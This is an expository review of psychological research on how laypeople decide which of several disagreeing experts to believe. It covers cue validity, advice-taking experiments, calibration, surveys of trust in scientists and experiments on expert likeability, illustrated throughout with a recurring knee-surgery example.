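# How laypeople choose which expert to believe: the psychological evidence

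## The layperson's problem and how psychologists study it

People who cannot check what an expert tells them have to judge the expert instead. Suppose a patient with a painful knee sees two surgeons. The first recommends an operation, and the second advises against it and prescribes exercise. Both have looked at the same scan, and the patient understands everything they say, but she can't tell which of them is right without knowing the clinical trials, the anatomy and how a few hundred similar patients fared. She can observe that the first surgeon never hesitated and that the second is a professor. Psychologists study which of these signs she will rely on and whether she should.

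The patient is a layperson only in the sense that she lacks the knowledge to check this claim directly. She may be well educated, since even a doctor is a layperson when it comes to bridges.

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave this problem a form that later writers took up, the "novice/2-expert problem" of whether someone who remains a novice can have good grounds for believing one expert over another. He contrasts the novice with a scientist judging a colleague, who can compare the colleague's answers with her own. The novice has no answers of her own, or none she is confident in. Much of what experts say is, in Goldman's term, esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot establish whether it is true. Sometimes she doesn't know the vocabulary, but she may also understand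 a sentence ("this cartilage will not heal by itself") and still have no way of checking it.

That leaves indirect evidence. Goldman lists five kinds: the arguments the experts exchange, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their competence (including degrees and licences), their interests and biases, and their track records. Track records help because laypeople can check some esoteric claims later. Grundmann's later essay *Experts* gives the example of a comet, which only an astronomer can predict but anyone can look for on the night. The knee case is harder to check because in a year the patient will know how her knee is, but not how it would have been under the other treatment.

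Goldman and Grundmann disagree about whether arguing well is evidence of expertise. Suppose one surgeon answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman takes this as a sign, though an inconclusive one, that the first knows more. Grundmann replies that a quack may perform as well as a competent expert, or better. Their dispute is about how often the better debater is also the better doctor, which researchers can measure.

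### Cue validity and cue use

A cue is an observable sign, such as a title or a steady voice, from which people infer that a source is right. Cue validity is how strongly the cue goes with actual accuracy in a given setting. Cue use is how strongly people's judgments follow the cue, whatever its validity. Philosophers draw nearly the same line. Grundmann requires of a good indicator that it make expertise likely and that laypeople have access to it, and *Trusting Scientific Experts in an Online World* puts the same two tests to any marker of trustworthiness. (Nearly, because a cue that people could use is not yet one that they do use. A hospital may publish its complication rates and no patient ever look at them.)

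The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, joins the two quantities. The truth stands on one side, the layperson's judgment on the other, and the cue between them is the lens through which she sees. In the simplest version there is a single cue, and everything is a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 with 0 for no linear relation. Say that experts' confidence correlates 0.3 with their accuracy (validity), and that laypeople's belief in experts correlates 0.8 with the experts' confidence (use). If nothing else links judgment to truth, the correlation between the two is

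0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

It is easiest to see why the numbers multiply when all three quantities are on a standard scale, with mean 0 and variance 1. Accuracy is then 0.3 times the cue plus a remainder, and judgment is 0.8 times the cue plus another remainder. Neither remainder correlates with the cue, and we assume that the remainders don't correlate with each other. Accuracy and judgment therefore share only the cue, and their correlation is the product of 0.3 and 0.8. The assumption about the remainders fails when the patient has a second source of information, such as a neighbour who had the same operation.

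A layperson who followed confidence perfectly, with a use of 1, would still reach only 0.3. A validity of 0.8 and a use of 0.3 also give 0.24, but in this case the cue is excellent and people mostly neglect it. Anyone who knows only that laypeople judge experts poorly cannot tell these two cases apart, although the first requires better cues and the second requires more attention to the existing cue.

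A cue's validity also changes with the setting. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, review earlier research in which confidence and accuracy often rose together, though the link was sometimes weak and in some studies absent. They add that many professional advisers earn their money when clients take their advice, right or wrong, which presumably encourages them to sound sure. Credentials can also mislead in individual cases. *Misplaced trust in expertise* describes people who wanted expert guidance on Covid-19 vaccines and took it from figures such as Luc Montagnier, a joint winner of the 2008 Nobel Prize in medicine, who promoted claims that the scientific community knew to be false. The paper draws on its authors' experience, not a survey. The people it describes still trusted expertise, but were misled by a cue that usually works.

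Even a weak cue helps a person who has nothing else to go on. Suppose that confident surgeons are right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question and hesitant ones 60%, and that their errors are independent. If 100 patients each consult one surgeon of each kind, both surgeons will be right in 42 cases and both wrong in 12. In the other 46 they disagree, so exactly one of them is right. It is the confident one in 28 cases (0.7 × 0.4) and the hesitant one in 18 (0.3 × 0.6). When a patient hears them disagree, the chance that the confident surgeon is right is therefore 28/46, or about 61%.

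When the surgeons disagree, the confident one's chance of being right drops from 70% to 61% and the hesitant one's from 60% to 39%, because the disagreement is evidence against both. If confident and hesitant surgeons are right equally often, each has a 50% chance. A patient who follows confidence when it is informative is doing the best she can, but she will still pick the wrong surgeon in 39 disagreements out of 100, so her mistakes do not show that she reasoned badly. When confidence is uninformative, following it is no worse than tossing a coin, unless it keeps her from looking at a cue that is informative.

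### Trust, reliance and the weight of advice

Trust differs from reliance in being an attitude rather than an act. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, repeat a widely used definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The knee patient may trust neither surgeon but still rely on one because her knee hurts.

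Sah and colleagues had participants rate an adviser on six statements, such as "I trusted my advisor", and recorded how far each participant moved toward the advice. The two measures correlated at 0.44 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second, so they shared about 19% and 4% of their variance. Some of the mismatch between the measures may be noise, since Sah and colleagues concede that the measure of movement may be the less reliable one. But *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* reports that advice taking depends on people's confidence in their own first answer as well as on their trust in the advice, so someone can think highly of an adviser and still keep her own answer because she was already sure of it.

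The usual measure of reliance comes from a laboratory task, the judge–adviser system. A participant makes an estimate, hears an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one, often with a reward for accuracy. In the version that Sah and colleagues used, participants guessed people's weight from photographs. Weight of advice (the "weight" has nothing to do with pounds) is the share of the distance to the adviser's estimate that the participant then moves. If she first says 150 pounds, the adviser says 170, and her final answer is 164, the weight is

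(164 − 150) / (170 − 150) = 14/20 = 0.7

A participant who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it fully scores 1. Whether a score of 0.7 is wise depends on the adviser. If the adviser is wrong, following the advice is called overreliance.

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 346 results from 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved their estimates 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when it suggested good advice. Moving halfway is a sensible benchmark when two independent estimates are about equally good, because averaging them cancels some of the error. People gave even favorably described advisers slightly less weight than that. Perhaps more oddly, they gave unfavorably described advisers nearly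 a third of the weight. The difference of 16 percentage points between the two is a rough measure of how much people use the description as a cue.

An average weight can mislead, though. A mean of 0.3 might come from a participant who moves 30% of the way every time, or from one who ignores the advice seven times out of ten and adopts it fully the other three. Love and colleagues recount that Soll and Larrick plotted the individual responses and found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1, so much of the apparent compromise comes from averaging the responses together. A smaller problem is that some researchers, including Sah and colleagues, divide absolute distances, so a participant who moves away from the advice, from 150 to 136, also scores 0.7 instead of the −0.7 that the signed version gives.

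Advice tasks measure reliance precisely but capture little else, so psychologists also use other methods. Surveys ask people what makes an expert believable, which measures attitudes rather than behavior. In described-expert experiments, participants read about an invented specialist while the researcher varies one detail, such as a degree or funding source, to isolate its effect. Presentation experiments keep the message constant and change its delivery. Records of real choices, such as which doctor people choose, show reliance when something is at stake, but the cues are harder to separate because a confident doctor may also be famous.

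The early advice experiments had a similar problem. Their advisers expressed whatever confidence they felt, and that confidence was often correlated with accuracy, so participants who followed it may have been sensible. Sah and colleagues therefore set confidence and accuracy independently. This design isolates cue use, but it can't measure cue validity, because the experimenter chooses how valid the cue is.

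### Two meanings of calibration

Calibration is the match between how sure a source says it is and how often it is right. In the statistical sense, a forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Many advice studies use the term more loosely. Sah and colleagues, following the psychologist Elizabeth Tenney and her collaborators, count an adviser as well calibrated if she is confident when right and unconfident when wrong.

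An adviser can do perfectly on one of these measures and badly on the other. If she is always 60% sure and is right 60% of the time, she is perfectly calibrated in the statistical sense, but her confidence doesn't help anyone tell her good answers from her bad ones. Another adviser is 95% sure whenever she is right and 85% sure whenever she is wrong. Her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones perfectly, but she is still badly overconfident, because every answer she is 85% sure of is wrong.

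The looser sense suits the way experts usually talk. In the experiments of *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), recorded advisers told participants either "I'm sure" or "I think", and neither phrase comes with a percentage that anyone could check. (Goldman uses the word in yet another way, which he takes from the philosopher Philip Kitcher: a scientist calibrates a colleague by comparing the colleague's views with her own. That is exactly what a layperson is in no position to do.)

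### Four accounts of why people follow cues

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo explain persuasion by how much effort people put into thinking about a message. People who have both the motive and the ability to think it through weigh its arguments. People who lack either one rely on peripheral cues, such as the speaker's title, which let them decide with little effort. Another cue is the speaker's confidence. Treating a more confident source as more likely to be right is called the confidence heuristic, which Sah and colleagues describe as effortless and intuitive. On Petty and Cacioppo's account, cues should matter most when people are hurried, distracted or bored, and least when they care about the answer and can follow the arguments. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, for example, recounts an experiment in which adults under mental load believed the consistently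 confident witness. The knee patient cares a great deal about the answer but cannot assess the evidence, so on this account she will rely on cues however hard she thinks.

Tenney and her colleagues explain belief in confident sources as an inference rather than the shortcut that Petty and Cacioppo describe. In their account, people start from a presumption of calibration, which means they assume that a source's confidence matches its accuracy until they see evidence otherwise. They therefore believe the confident source at first, but a visible error removes the basis for that belief. An error should damage a confident witness's credibility more than a hesitant one's, and *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) reports this pattern. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don’t)*, reason that credibility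 depends on whether sources had good grounds for what they believed. A witness who was wrong but said she wasn't sure has shown that she knows the limits of her knowledge. Sah and colleagues point out that without information about accuracy, the presumption and the heuristic both lead people to believe the more confident adviser more. Only experiments that let participants discover errors can distinguish between the two explanations.

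Dan Sperber and colleagues set out a third account in 2010, and Hugo Mercier developed it in 2020. They argue from evolution that if listeners were easy to fool, speakers would exploit them until listening was no longer worthwhile. People should therefore have what Sperber and colleagues call epistemic vigilance, a set of mental checks on the speaker (is she competent, does she mean well?) and on the claim (does it fit with what I already know?). On this view, people discount a stranger's word by default, look out for a motive to deceive, and stop following a cue once they can see that it fails. They have much less information to guide these checks when they never find out who was right.

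The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that people's choice of expert depends on the groups they belong to. On some questions, such as climate change and vaccine safety, a person's stance has come to signal group membership. One person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but it may lose her friends, so she has a reason to believe the experts who agree with her group. Kahan's theory predicts that people will see the same scientist, with the same degrees, as more of an expert when his conclusion supports their side. It also predicts that skill at reasoning won't remove this bias and may make it worse, because skilled reasoners are better at finding fault with experts whose conclusions they dislike. The theory makes no particular prediction about questions that don't signal group membership.

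Suppose the knee patient learns that the confident surgeon misjudged a similar case last year and was just as sure of himself then. If she follows cues to save effort, the news matters only if she stops to think about it. If she had presumed that he was calibrated, she should now trust him less, possibly less than his hesitant colleague. A vigilant patient would also trust him less, and would want to know whether he earns more when he operates. Kahan's account makes no prediction about knee surgery, but for a vaccine it predicts that she would excuse the error in an expert from her own camp and remember it in one from the other.

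## Surveys of what people say makes an expert believable

One way to find out why the knee patient believes one surgeon over the other is to ask her. Some researchers show people an expert and have them rate him on a list of adjectives. Others survey whole populations about how much they trust scientists, or ask people which cues on a list they would rely on. The answers show what people notice and what they think should count. They are weaker evidence of what persuades them, because a patient may sincerely give a surgeon's title as her reason when his voice convinced her.

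### Expertise, integrity and benevolence

Aristotle held that a persuasive speaker needs practical intelligence, a virtuous character and good will. In the 1950s, persuasion researchers at Yale reduced the list to expertness and trustworthiness. In 1995, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, writing about trust between employees and supervisors, again listed three qualities: ability, integrity and benevolence. Integrity means being honest and following the standards of one's profession, and benevolence means caring about the interests of the people one informs.

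In *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015) asked whether laypeople judge a scientist they have never met on these same qualities. Together the qualities make up epistemic trustworthiness, which is how far people should rely on a source for knowledge. The researchers wrote 18 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as honest–dishonest, each with a seven-point scale. In the first study, 237 people, mostly young and well educated, read a blog post in which an invented scientist described his experiment with a drug meant to sharpen thinking, and then rated him on these scales. His photograph was blurred so that his looks would not affect the ratings.

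Hendriks and colleagues used factor analysis on the ratings, which groups items by how people's answers to them vary together. If participants who call the blogger competent also tend to call him qualified, whatever they think of his honesty, the two words probably reflect one underlying judgment, or factor. The researchers tried two, three and four factors and kept three, because almost every word was then clearly associated with only one factor. They dropped "reliable", which was associated with two factors, and "impartial", which was associated with none.

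"Competent", "qualified" and "experienced" belonged to the expertise factor, and "honest" and "sincere" to integrity. The strongest words in the benevolence factor were "ethical" and "moral", which many readers would have put under integrity, followed by "responsible" and "considerate".

That first analysis was exploratory, meaning that the grouping came from the data. In a confirmatory analysis, researchers fix the grouping in advance and test how well it reproduces the correlations in a new sample. Hendriks and colleagues did this with 345 students, who read the same blog post. The three factors fitted well by the usual standards after the researchers dropped "helpful" and "unselfish" and allowed an extra link between "fair" and "just". The final version, the Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory, has 14 word pairs. Because the students' data helped to shape this version, they are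 not a fully independent test of it.

Without "impartial" and "unselfish", the inventory has no word for self-interest. A patient who suspects that her surgeon recommends operations because he earns more from them could express this only through "honest" or "moral". The gap came about for statistical reasons, but it matters because interests and biases were one of the five kinds of evidence on Goldman's list.

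In a third study, 137 people rated six possible authors of a blog post on neurology. The researchers wrote a favorable and an unfavorable description for each quality. For expertise, they contrasted an internationally recognized professor with a third-semester medical student who also worked in a restaurant or bar. For integrity, they contrasted a neurologist who had pledged to publish all his data with one whose colleagues reported that he had withheld contrary findings. For benevolence, they contrasted a neurologist who wanted his research to help patients with one accused of releasing a drug for his company without adequately studying its side effects. The table shows the difference between the ratings of the favorable and unfavorable authors, in points on the seven-point scale.

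| Quality that the descriptions varied | Gap in rated expertise | Gap in rated integrity | Gap in rated benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 2.57 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Integrity | 1.15 | 3.53 | 3.28 |
| Benevolence | 1.17 | 3.26 | 3.99 |

Ratings on each scale changed most when the description concerned the quality that scale was meant to measure, as Hendriks and colleagues had predicted. People clearly distinguished expertise from the other two qualities. The evidence that they separate integrity from benevolence is much weaker, because a description of either one moved both ratings by more than three points. This is partly because the descriptions overlapped, since a man who releases a drug without proper safety studies has also broken the standards of his profession.

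The bottom two rows also show that information about an author's honesty affected ratings of his expertise. The neurologist who had withheld findings scored 4.75 for expertise and the one who published everything scored 5.90, although neither description mentioned training or skill. Inexperience had little effect on perceived honesty, with the student scoring 4.62 for integrity and the professor 4.99. The comparison is a bit unfair, because withholding data is serious misconduct and being a student is not a fault. Later sections cover experiments that manipulate honesty and warmth directly.

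Factor analysis can't identify a quality that none of the 18 adjective pairs describes, however much people care about it. The count of three dimensions therefore depends on this list, and researchers who started with other lists have found different numbers of dimensions.

### Trust in scientists in 68 countries

Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, added openness, meaning willingness to listen to others and to be transparent. Their twelve questions covered the competence, integrity, benevolence and openness of scientists in general, whereas the Muenster inventory is about one particular expert. They surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023, almost all of them online. They set quotas for age and gender and weighted each sample to bring it closer to its country's population.

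The overall mean was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "neither high nor low". No country's average fell in the range the researchers call low. Competence had the highest mean.

| Dimension | Mean (1 to 5) | An example of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 4.02 | 78% think scientists are qualified to do high-impact research |
| Integrity | 3.58 | 57% think most scientists are honest |
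| Benevolence | 3.55 | 56% think most scientists care about people's well-being |
| Openness | 3.33 | 42% think scientists pay attention to others' views |

The lower figures for integrity and benevolence mostly reflect indecision. Only 11% of respondents called scientists dishonest, while 31% chose the midpoint. Similarly, 15% said scientists were unconcerned about people's well-being, and 29% chose the midpoint.

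Women, older people, city dwellers, religious people and people with higher incomes trusted scientists more, but the differences were very small. University education had a standardized coefficient of 0.035, where 0 means no relation, and in most countries Cologna and colleagues found little or no credible evidence that it mattered. People who preferred social hierarchy trusted scientists less, and the coefficient for this preference (−0.098) was nearly three times the size of the one for education. Trust was also lower among people who held science-related populist beliefs, meaning that they considered ordinary people's common sense superior to scientific expertise. This is partly because the two measures overlap. People with these beliefs already deny that scientists are knowledgeable and act in the public interest, and the trust questions cover much of the same ground.

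Politics mattered less than the American debate might suggest. Conservatives trusted scientists somewhat less on average, but trust was not credibly related to a liberal or conservative outlook in 48 countries, or to position on the left–right scale in 41. In parts of Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa, people on the right trusted scientists more than people on the left did. These averages do not test Kahan's theory that people choose experts who agree with their group, because his predictions concern particular disputes, and a conservative who trusts scientists in general may still disbelieve a climatologist.

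Newspapers like to turn such data into a league table of countries, and here the survey is on weak ground. Suppose that a person's answer to one question depends on her actual trust in a simple way:

answer = a + b × trust

The number b is how much the answer rises with trust, and a is a starting point that depends on the wording and on local habits of answering. Psychologists call it configural invariance when the same questions belong to the same dimensions in every country, metric invariance when b is also the same everywhere, and scalar invariance when a is the same too. Cologna and colleagues could establish only configural invariance.

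For example, two countries might both have an average trust of exactly 4 and a b of 0.9. In the first country a is 0, so the average answer is 3.6. In the second, the translated word for "honest" is a little weaker and people agree to it more readily, so a is 0.3 and the average answer is 3.9. The second country would rank well above the first, although its people trust scientists no more. If b differs as well, even the size of a gap is not meaningful. Comparisons between groups within one country are safer because everyone there answered the same translation, provided the groups use the scale in the same way.

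The relatively low scores in Russia, Kazakhstan and some other formerly Soviet or Soviet-allied countries may therefore reflect lower trust, a different way of answering, or both. The samples in Ghana, India, Kenya, Nigeria and a few other countries also probably included too many educated people, because respondents there took the survey in English or French. The finding that most people in most places lean toward trust is more reliable than any country's position, since a shift of a few tenths of a point would not overturn it.

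### Which quality counts most

The quality people rate highest in scientists, competence, may not be the one that matters most for trust. If nearly everyone thinks scientists are competent, competence cannot explain why some people trust them and others don't. Researchers need to ask people for their reasons or see how trust changes when the qualities vary.

Seyd, Hamm and colleagues (2024), in *‘Follow the science’*, describe earlier surveys in which people explained in their own words why they trust scientists. Expertise and competence ranked ahead of integrity and benevolence. Because other studies had found that benevolence counted as much as competence or more, Seyd and colleagues ran their own test in February 2022, with about 1,500 people each in Britain and the United States.

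Roughly half of these people saw pairs of imaginary scientists who advised the government on Covid-19, and chose the one in each pair they would trust more for reliable information. The scientists differed in eight respects, and the researchers estimated the effect of each while averaging over the others. Describing a scientist's work as high rather than low quality raised the chance of being chosen by 27 percentage points. Describing the scientist as in touch with everyday life added 14 points, as concerned for ordinary people 13, as always admitting when evidence contradicted earlier claims 12, and as publishing all data 10.

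Seyd and colleagues stress competence, but independence from politicians mattered almost as much. Participants chose scientists who went by the evidence alone 61% of the time, and those who adjusted their decisions to politicians' beliefs 40% of the time. Independence would presumably fall under integrity in the Muenster scheme, and integrity then looks far more important than it does from the 12 points for honesty alone.

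This design also gave competence an advantage, because the researchers told participants about "high-quality work", which is close to what a layperson can't observe. The knee patient has to infer the quality of the surgeon's work from his manner or his title, and his visible concern for her may count for more when she can't see his skill.

The same respondents also answered ordinary survey questions, and their answers ranked the qualities differently. People who thought that scientists had never followed the official Covid-19 rules trusted them 3.3 points less, on a scale from 0 to 10, than people who thought that scientists had nearly always followed them. People who strongly agreed that scientists' predictions of infections had often been wrong trusted them 1.9 points less than people who strongly disagreed. In these answers, behavior seems to matter more than competence. But people who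 already distrust scientists will more readily believe that they broke the rules, so distrust may explain part of the 3.3 points. The view that scientists never followed the rules is also extreme, which makes the two gaps harder to compare. The choice experiment is better evidence of what causes trust, because the researchers assigned the scientists' qualities.

### Twenty-two cues for choosing between groups of scientists

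In a survey about scientists in general, nobody has to choose between two experts who disagree, as the knee patient does. Johnson's *An Audience-Centered Analysis of Cues to Which Group of Disputing Scientists is More Credible* (2022) came closer, though it dealt with groups of scientists rather than individuals. In October 2015, Johnson surveyed 534 members of an American online panel. Each read about one real dispute: what dark matter consists of, how far people should cut down on salt, or whether to stress the benefits or the risks of nanotechnology. They then rated 22 cues that might help someone decide which side was right.

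The cues included degrees, awards, years of experience, the scientists' nationality, their chances of making money from their position, the share of studies on each side, and whether independent teams had replicated the results. Respondents answered five questions about each cue, including how reliably it indicates which group is more competent, how often their information sources report it, and how often they had used it. They then picked the three best and three worst cues.

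Respondents rated experience and a relevant advanced degree highest. People who had tried to settle a scientific dispute for themselves also favored replication and the use of control groups, while people with less interest in such disputes favored awards and the positions of organizations they trust. Past accuracy ranked lower than Goldman's argument would suggest, since the less interested respondents did not put it near the top. The lowest-rated cues were whether the respondent would personally benefit from a position and whether the scientists could gain promotion, a patent or a business from it. Respondents also gave little weight to nationality or to whether the scientists resembled them in age, gender or ethnic group.

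The low rating of financial interests is odd, because people readily brought up money in the three focus groups, with 35 participants, that Johnson ran before the survey. He suggests that survey respondents may have assumed both sides had something to gain, in which case they would have been right to think the cue would not help them choose. The wording may also have contributed, since the rating question asked about competence, and a scientist with a patent at stake may be competent but biased. But interests also did badly when respondents picked the best and worst cues for judging which group was more likely to be correct.

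The sample behind the rankings has some weaknesses. Each respondent made 110 ratings, scoring 22 cues on five questions, and only about a quarter never gave a cue the same score on all five. Johnson based his main rankings on the 346 who did so for no more than five cues, and he reports that those who never did so gave much the same rankings. Simine Vazire, a psychologist who reviewed the paper openly, found the results hard to follow and asked whether he had settled the sample size and the rules for excluding answers in advance. The panel was also more educated and more female than the country, and Johnson thinks its education may have favored cues about research quality.

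Johnson calls these ratings expressed value, meaning how good people say a cue is. He distinguishes this from persuasive value, which is whether seeing the cue changes people's minds, and normative value, which is how good experts judge it to be. Persuasive value is close to cue use. Normative value is related to cue validity but differs from it, since experts can be wrong about which scientists tend to be right.

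For eight of the cues, Johnson could compare what people say makes an expert believable with what affects their choices. In experiments on three disputes, participants learned that a cue favored one side, and the researchers measured how much more often they then chose that side. The cues' ranking by this effect correlated at .71 with their ranking in the survey. If this is Kendall's coefficient, which Johnson uses elsewhere in the paper, and no cues were tied, the two rankings agreed on the order of 24 of the 28 pairs of cues.

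That is better than a sceptic about self-report would expect, but the comparison covers only eight cues, and Johnson says it does not validate the survey's rankings as a whole. It also compares averages across different people, and a group can be right about which cues tend to sway people even if many of its members are wrong about what swayed them.

### Thinking aloud about experts on YouTube

A rating scale presents people with cues they might never have noticed on their own. Biermann and Taddicken (2026), in *However I Judge it*, avoided this by showing 33 people real YouTube videos about Covid-19 and having them say what they were thinking. The speakers included both genuine experts and what the researchers call feigned experts, people who present themselves as experts without the necessary knowledge.

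All 33 participants said the speaker's background, such as credentials or an affiliation, was crucial. They also compared each speaker with their idea of how a scientist talks and behaves, and generally trusted the feigned experts less because those speakers didn't match it. These cues worked fairly well overall in this sample, but a feigned expert could still earn a favorable judgment with a stated background and either the right appearance or some scientific jargon.

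The participants' confidence in credentials agrees with Johnson's rankings, but YouTube viewers hear only a speaker's claim to a background, which an impostor can make as easily as a professor. Johnson's respondents rated "has an advanced degree in a closely related field" as a fact about the scientists, and the experiments on titles, in a later section, mostly treat the credential as a fact too. The interviews can show that people believe false claims to credentials and how they talk themselves into it, but 33 participants are too few to show how common this is.

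### The limits of self-report

The title of Biermann and Taddicken's paper includes the phrase "I think it's a gut feeling", which points to the main weakness of asking people for their reasons. People who think aloud can report only the cues that come to mind. If a slower voice or a familiar accent made a listener slightly more willing to believe the speaker, she may not have noticed. She may then explain the feeling with a reason that seems sensible, such as the speaker's degree. To measure the voice's effect, a researcher would have to play the same words to other people in a different voice.

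People may also report the cues they think they ought to use. In Johnson's survey, the ranking of cues by reliability closely matched the ranking by how often respondents said they used them, with a correlation of .82. Respondents may rely on the cues they consider best, or they may just as easily have wanted to look sensible to a researcher. Johnson's data can't separate these explanations.

This problem affects ratings of a particular expert less, since respondents only have to say what they think of the expert, not why. Such ratings still predict behavior imperfectly. In the experiments by Sah and colleagues, stated trust was only loosely related to advice taking. Hendriks and colleagues leave it to further research whether rating an expert highly on their inventory leads people to follow that expert's advice.

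None of these surveys measures cue validity. Johnson's respondents put experience near the top, but he did not check whether the more experienced side in a scientific dispute is usually right, and for dark matter nobody could have checked. Laypeople's agreement on the best cues shows that they share a belief about expertise, but finding out whether that belief is true would require evidence about the accuracy of the experts' answers.

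General trust in scientists is also a poor guide to which of two scientists someone will believe. As a rough model, suppose the knee patient's belief in a surgeon is her trust in surgeons generally plus her impression of this one. If her general trust is 4, and she adds 0.5 for the confident surgeon and 0.2 for the hesitant one, she believes the confident surgeon more by 0.3. If a scandal lowers her general trust to 3, both surgeons lose a point and the difference is still 0.3. The model is too simple if distrust makes her look harder for signs of greed, which might hurt one surgeon more than the other. But if the model is roughly right, a country could score high in the 68-country survey while its people choose badly between rival experts.

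General trust matters much more when only one of the two advisers is a surgeon. If the other is a healer who promises to mend the knee with magnets, only the surgeon loses the point, and that may be enough to make the patient choose the healer.

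## Experiments on experts' warmth, honesty and good intentions

A patient may believe her surgeon because she likes him, or like him because he told her something she was ready to believe. A survey that measures both liking and belief can't show which came first. A described-expert experiment can, because it randomly assigns readers to descriptions of an invented expert as warm or cold, candid or evasive, helpful or self-interested. If one group then believes the same claim more than another, and the groups are large enough to rule out chance, the description caused the difference.

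Some researchers ask readers how much they trust the expert, and others ask whether they believe the expert's claim or would act on it. The question matters because a description of the expert can greatly change readers' trust in the expert while barely changing their belief in the claim.

### The competent but cold scientist

Much of this research starts from the stereotype that scientists know a lot but aren't warm. Fiske and Dupree (2014), in *Gaining trust as well as respect in communicating to motivated audiences*, argue that listeners see trustworthiness as the motivation to tell the truth, as distinct from knowing it. People quickly decide whether a speaker seems to be on their side, and if so, they see the speaker as warm. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Matter of Trust — and Narrative* quotes Fiske as saying of scientists that "our intentions are not necessarily trusted".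 She found that many people suspect scientists of wanting more research money or wanting to hurt corporations.

"Warmth" covers several qualities in this literature. *Testing how different narrative perspectives achieve communication objectives and goals* includes openness, honesty, sincerity and sociability, and COMPASS's *Is cold but competent a problem in science communication*, a report on a talk by Fiske, notes that the word doesn't quite mean "likeable". The knee patient has good reason to judge these qualities separately, since a surgeon can be sociable and dishonest.

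Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens (2024), in *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists*, measured morality and warmth separately. Each of their 2,780 American participants rated four kinds of scientist on competence, assertiveness, morality (with word pairs such as unfair–fair) and warmth (cold–warm, uncaring–caring). On a scale from 1 to 7, every occupation scored above the midpoint for warmth, though economists only just did, at 4.04. Zoologists scored 6.09, slightly higher than their score for competence. Overall, Americans see most scientists as less warm than competent, but not as cold.

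Morality predicted trust far better than warmth did. With the other ratings held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in rated morality was associated with an increase of 0.44 standard deviations in trust. The figures were 0.19 for competence, 0.08 for warmth and 0.05 for assertiveness. Participants rated psychologists much warmer than mathematicians (5.48 against 4.22) but trusted mathematicians more (5.27 against 4.89). They also divided 100 points of influence over an unnamed national problem among scientists, politicians, their own families and others. Warmth made no detectable difference to this division when the other ratings were held constant.

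The 0.08 may understate how much friendliness matters, because it is what remains after the analysis has taken morality into account. On its own, warmth correlated 0.43 with trust. If a friendly manner leads people to think that a scientist is honest, and they trust him for that reason, then holding morality constant removes this effect of friendliness. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that their data are correlational and call for experiments.

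### Likeable and dislikeable expert witnesses

In *Likeability and Expert Persuasion*, Younan and Martire (2021) independently varied an expert's manner and the quality of his evidence. Participants played jurors in the sentencing of a convicted murderer. A psychologist testified that the man would probably be violent again, and the jurors chose between death and life in prison.

In the strong version of the testimony, the psychologist had a doctorate from Yale and 14 years of experience assessing violence. He had interviewed the defendant for 15 hours, used a validated method, and testified equally often for prosecution and defense. In the weak version, he was a psychotherapist with two years in practice. He had talked to the defendant for half an hour, altered the method, and worked mostly for the prosecution, and a law enforcement official on the same case had checked his opinion.

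The likeable psychologist said "we", praised other people's work and disagreed politely. The dislikeable one praised himself, contradicted people aggressively and complained that the lawyers' questions were redundant. In the first study, 218 people read transcripts. In the second, which had 238 participants, those given the likeable or dislikeable psychologist watched a video of an actor performing part of the testimony. A neutral group read a transcript from which the researchers had removed the signs of either manner.

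Jurors rated the expert's credibility and the value and weight of his testimony from 0 to 100. The table shows the averages.

| Expert's manner | Study 1, strong evidence | Study 1, weak evidence | Study 2, strong evidence | Study 2, weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 84.5 | 62.7 | 80.6 | 66.9 |
| Neutral | not tested | not tested | 83.5 | 62.8 |
| Dislikeable | 72.8 | 47.9 | 69.1 | 53.2 |

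Averaged over the manners, strong evidence raised ratings by about 23 points in the first study and 17 in the second. A likeable manner raised them by about 13 points in both studies, compared with a dislikeable one. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in ratings associated with one manipulation, after excluding the variation due to the others. For the quality of the evidence, it was 0.19 in the first study and 0.13 in the second. For manner, it was 0.07 in both.

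Quality therefore mattered more than likeability, but the design favoured that result. The strong and weak versions differed in eight respects at once, and few real juries hear experts who differ so much in quality. Even so, in the second study the dislikeable expert with strong evidence scored only slightly higher (69.1) than the likeable one with weak evidence (66.9). The gap was ten points in the first study, so the near tie may be partly chance.

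The neutral group helps show whether warmth helps or coldness hurts. Averaged over both kinds of evidence, the neutral expert did as well as the likeable one, and both beat the dislikeable one by about 12 points. Younan and Martire conclude that being disliked hurts experts and that being liked doesn't help them. I am less sure of the second conclusion, because jurors rated the neutral expert 38 out of 50 for likeability and the likeable one 40, a difference that could easily be chance.

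No expert in the experiment was clearly more likeable than neutral, so it can't show the effect of extra warmth. The neutral group also read the material while the other groups watched it, which makes the groups harder to compare.

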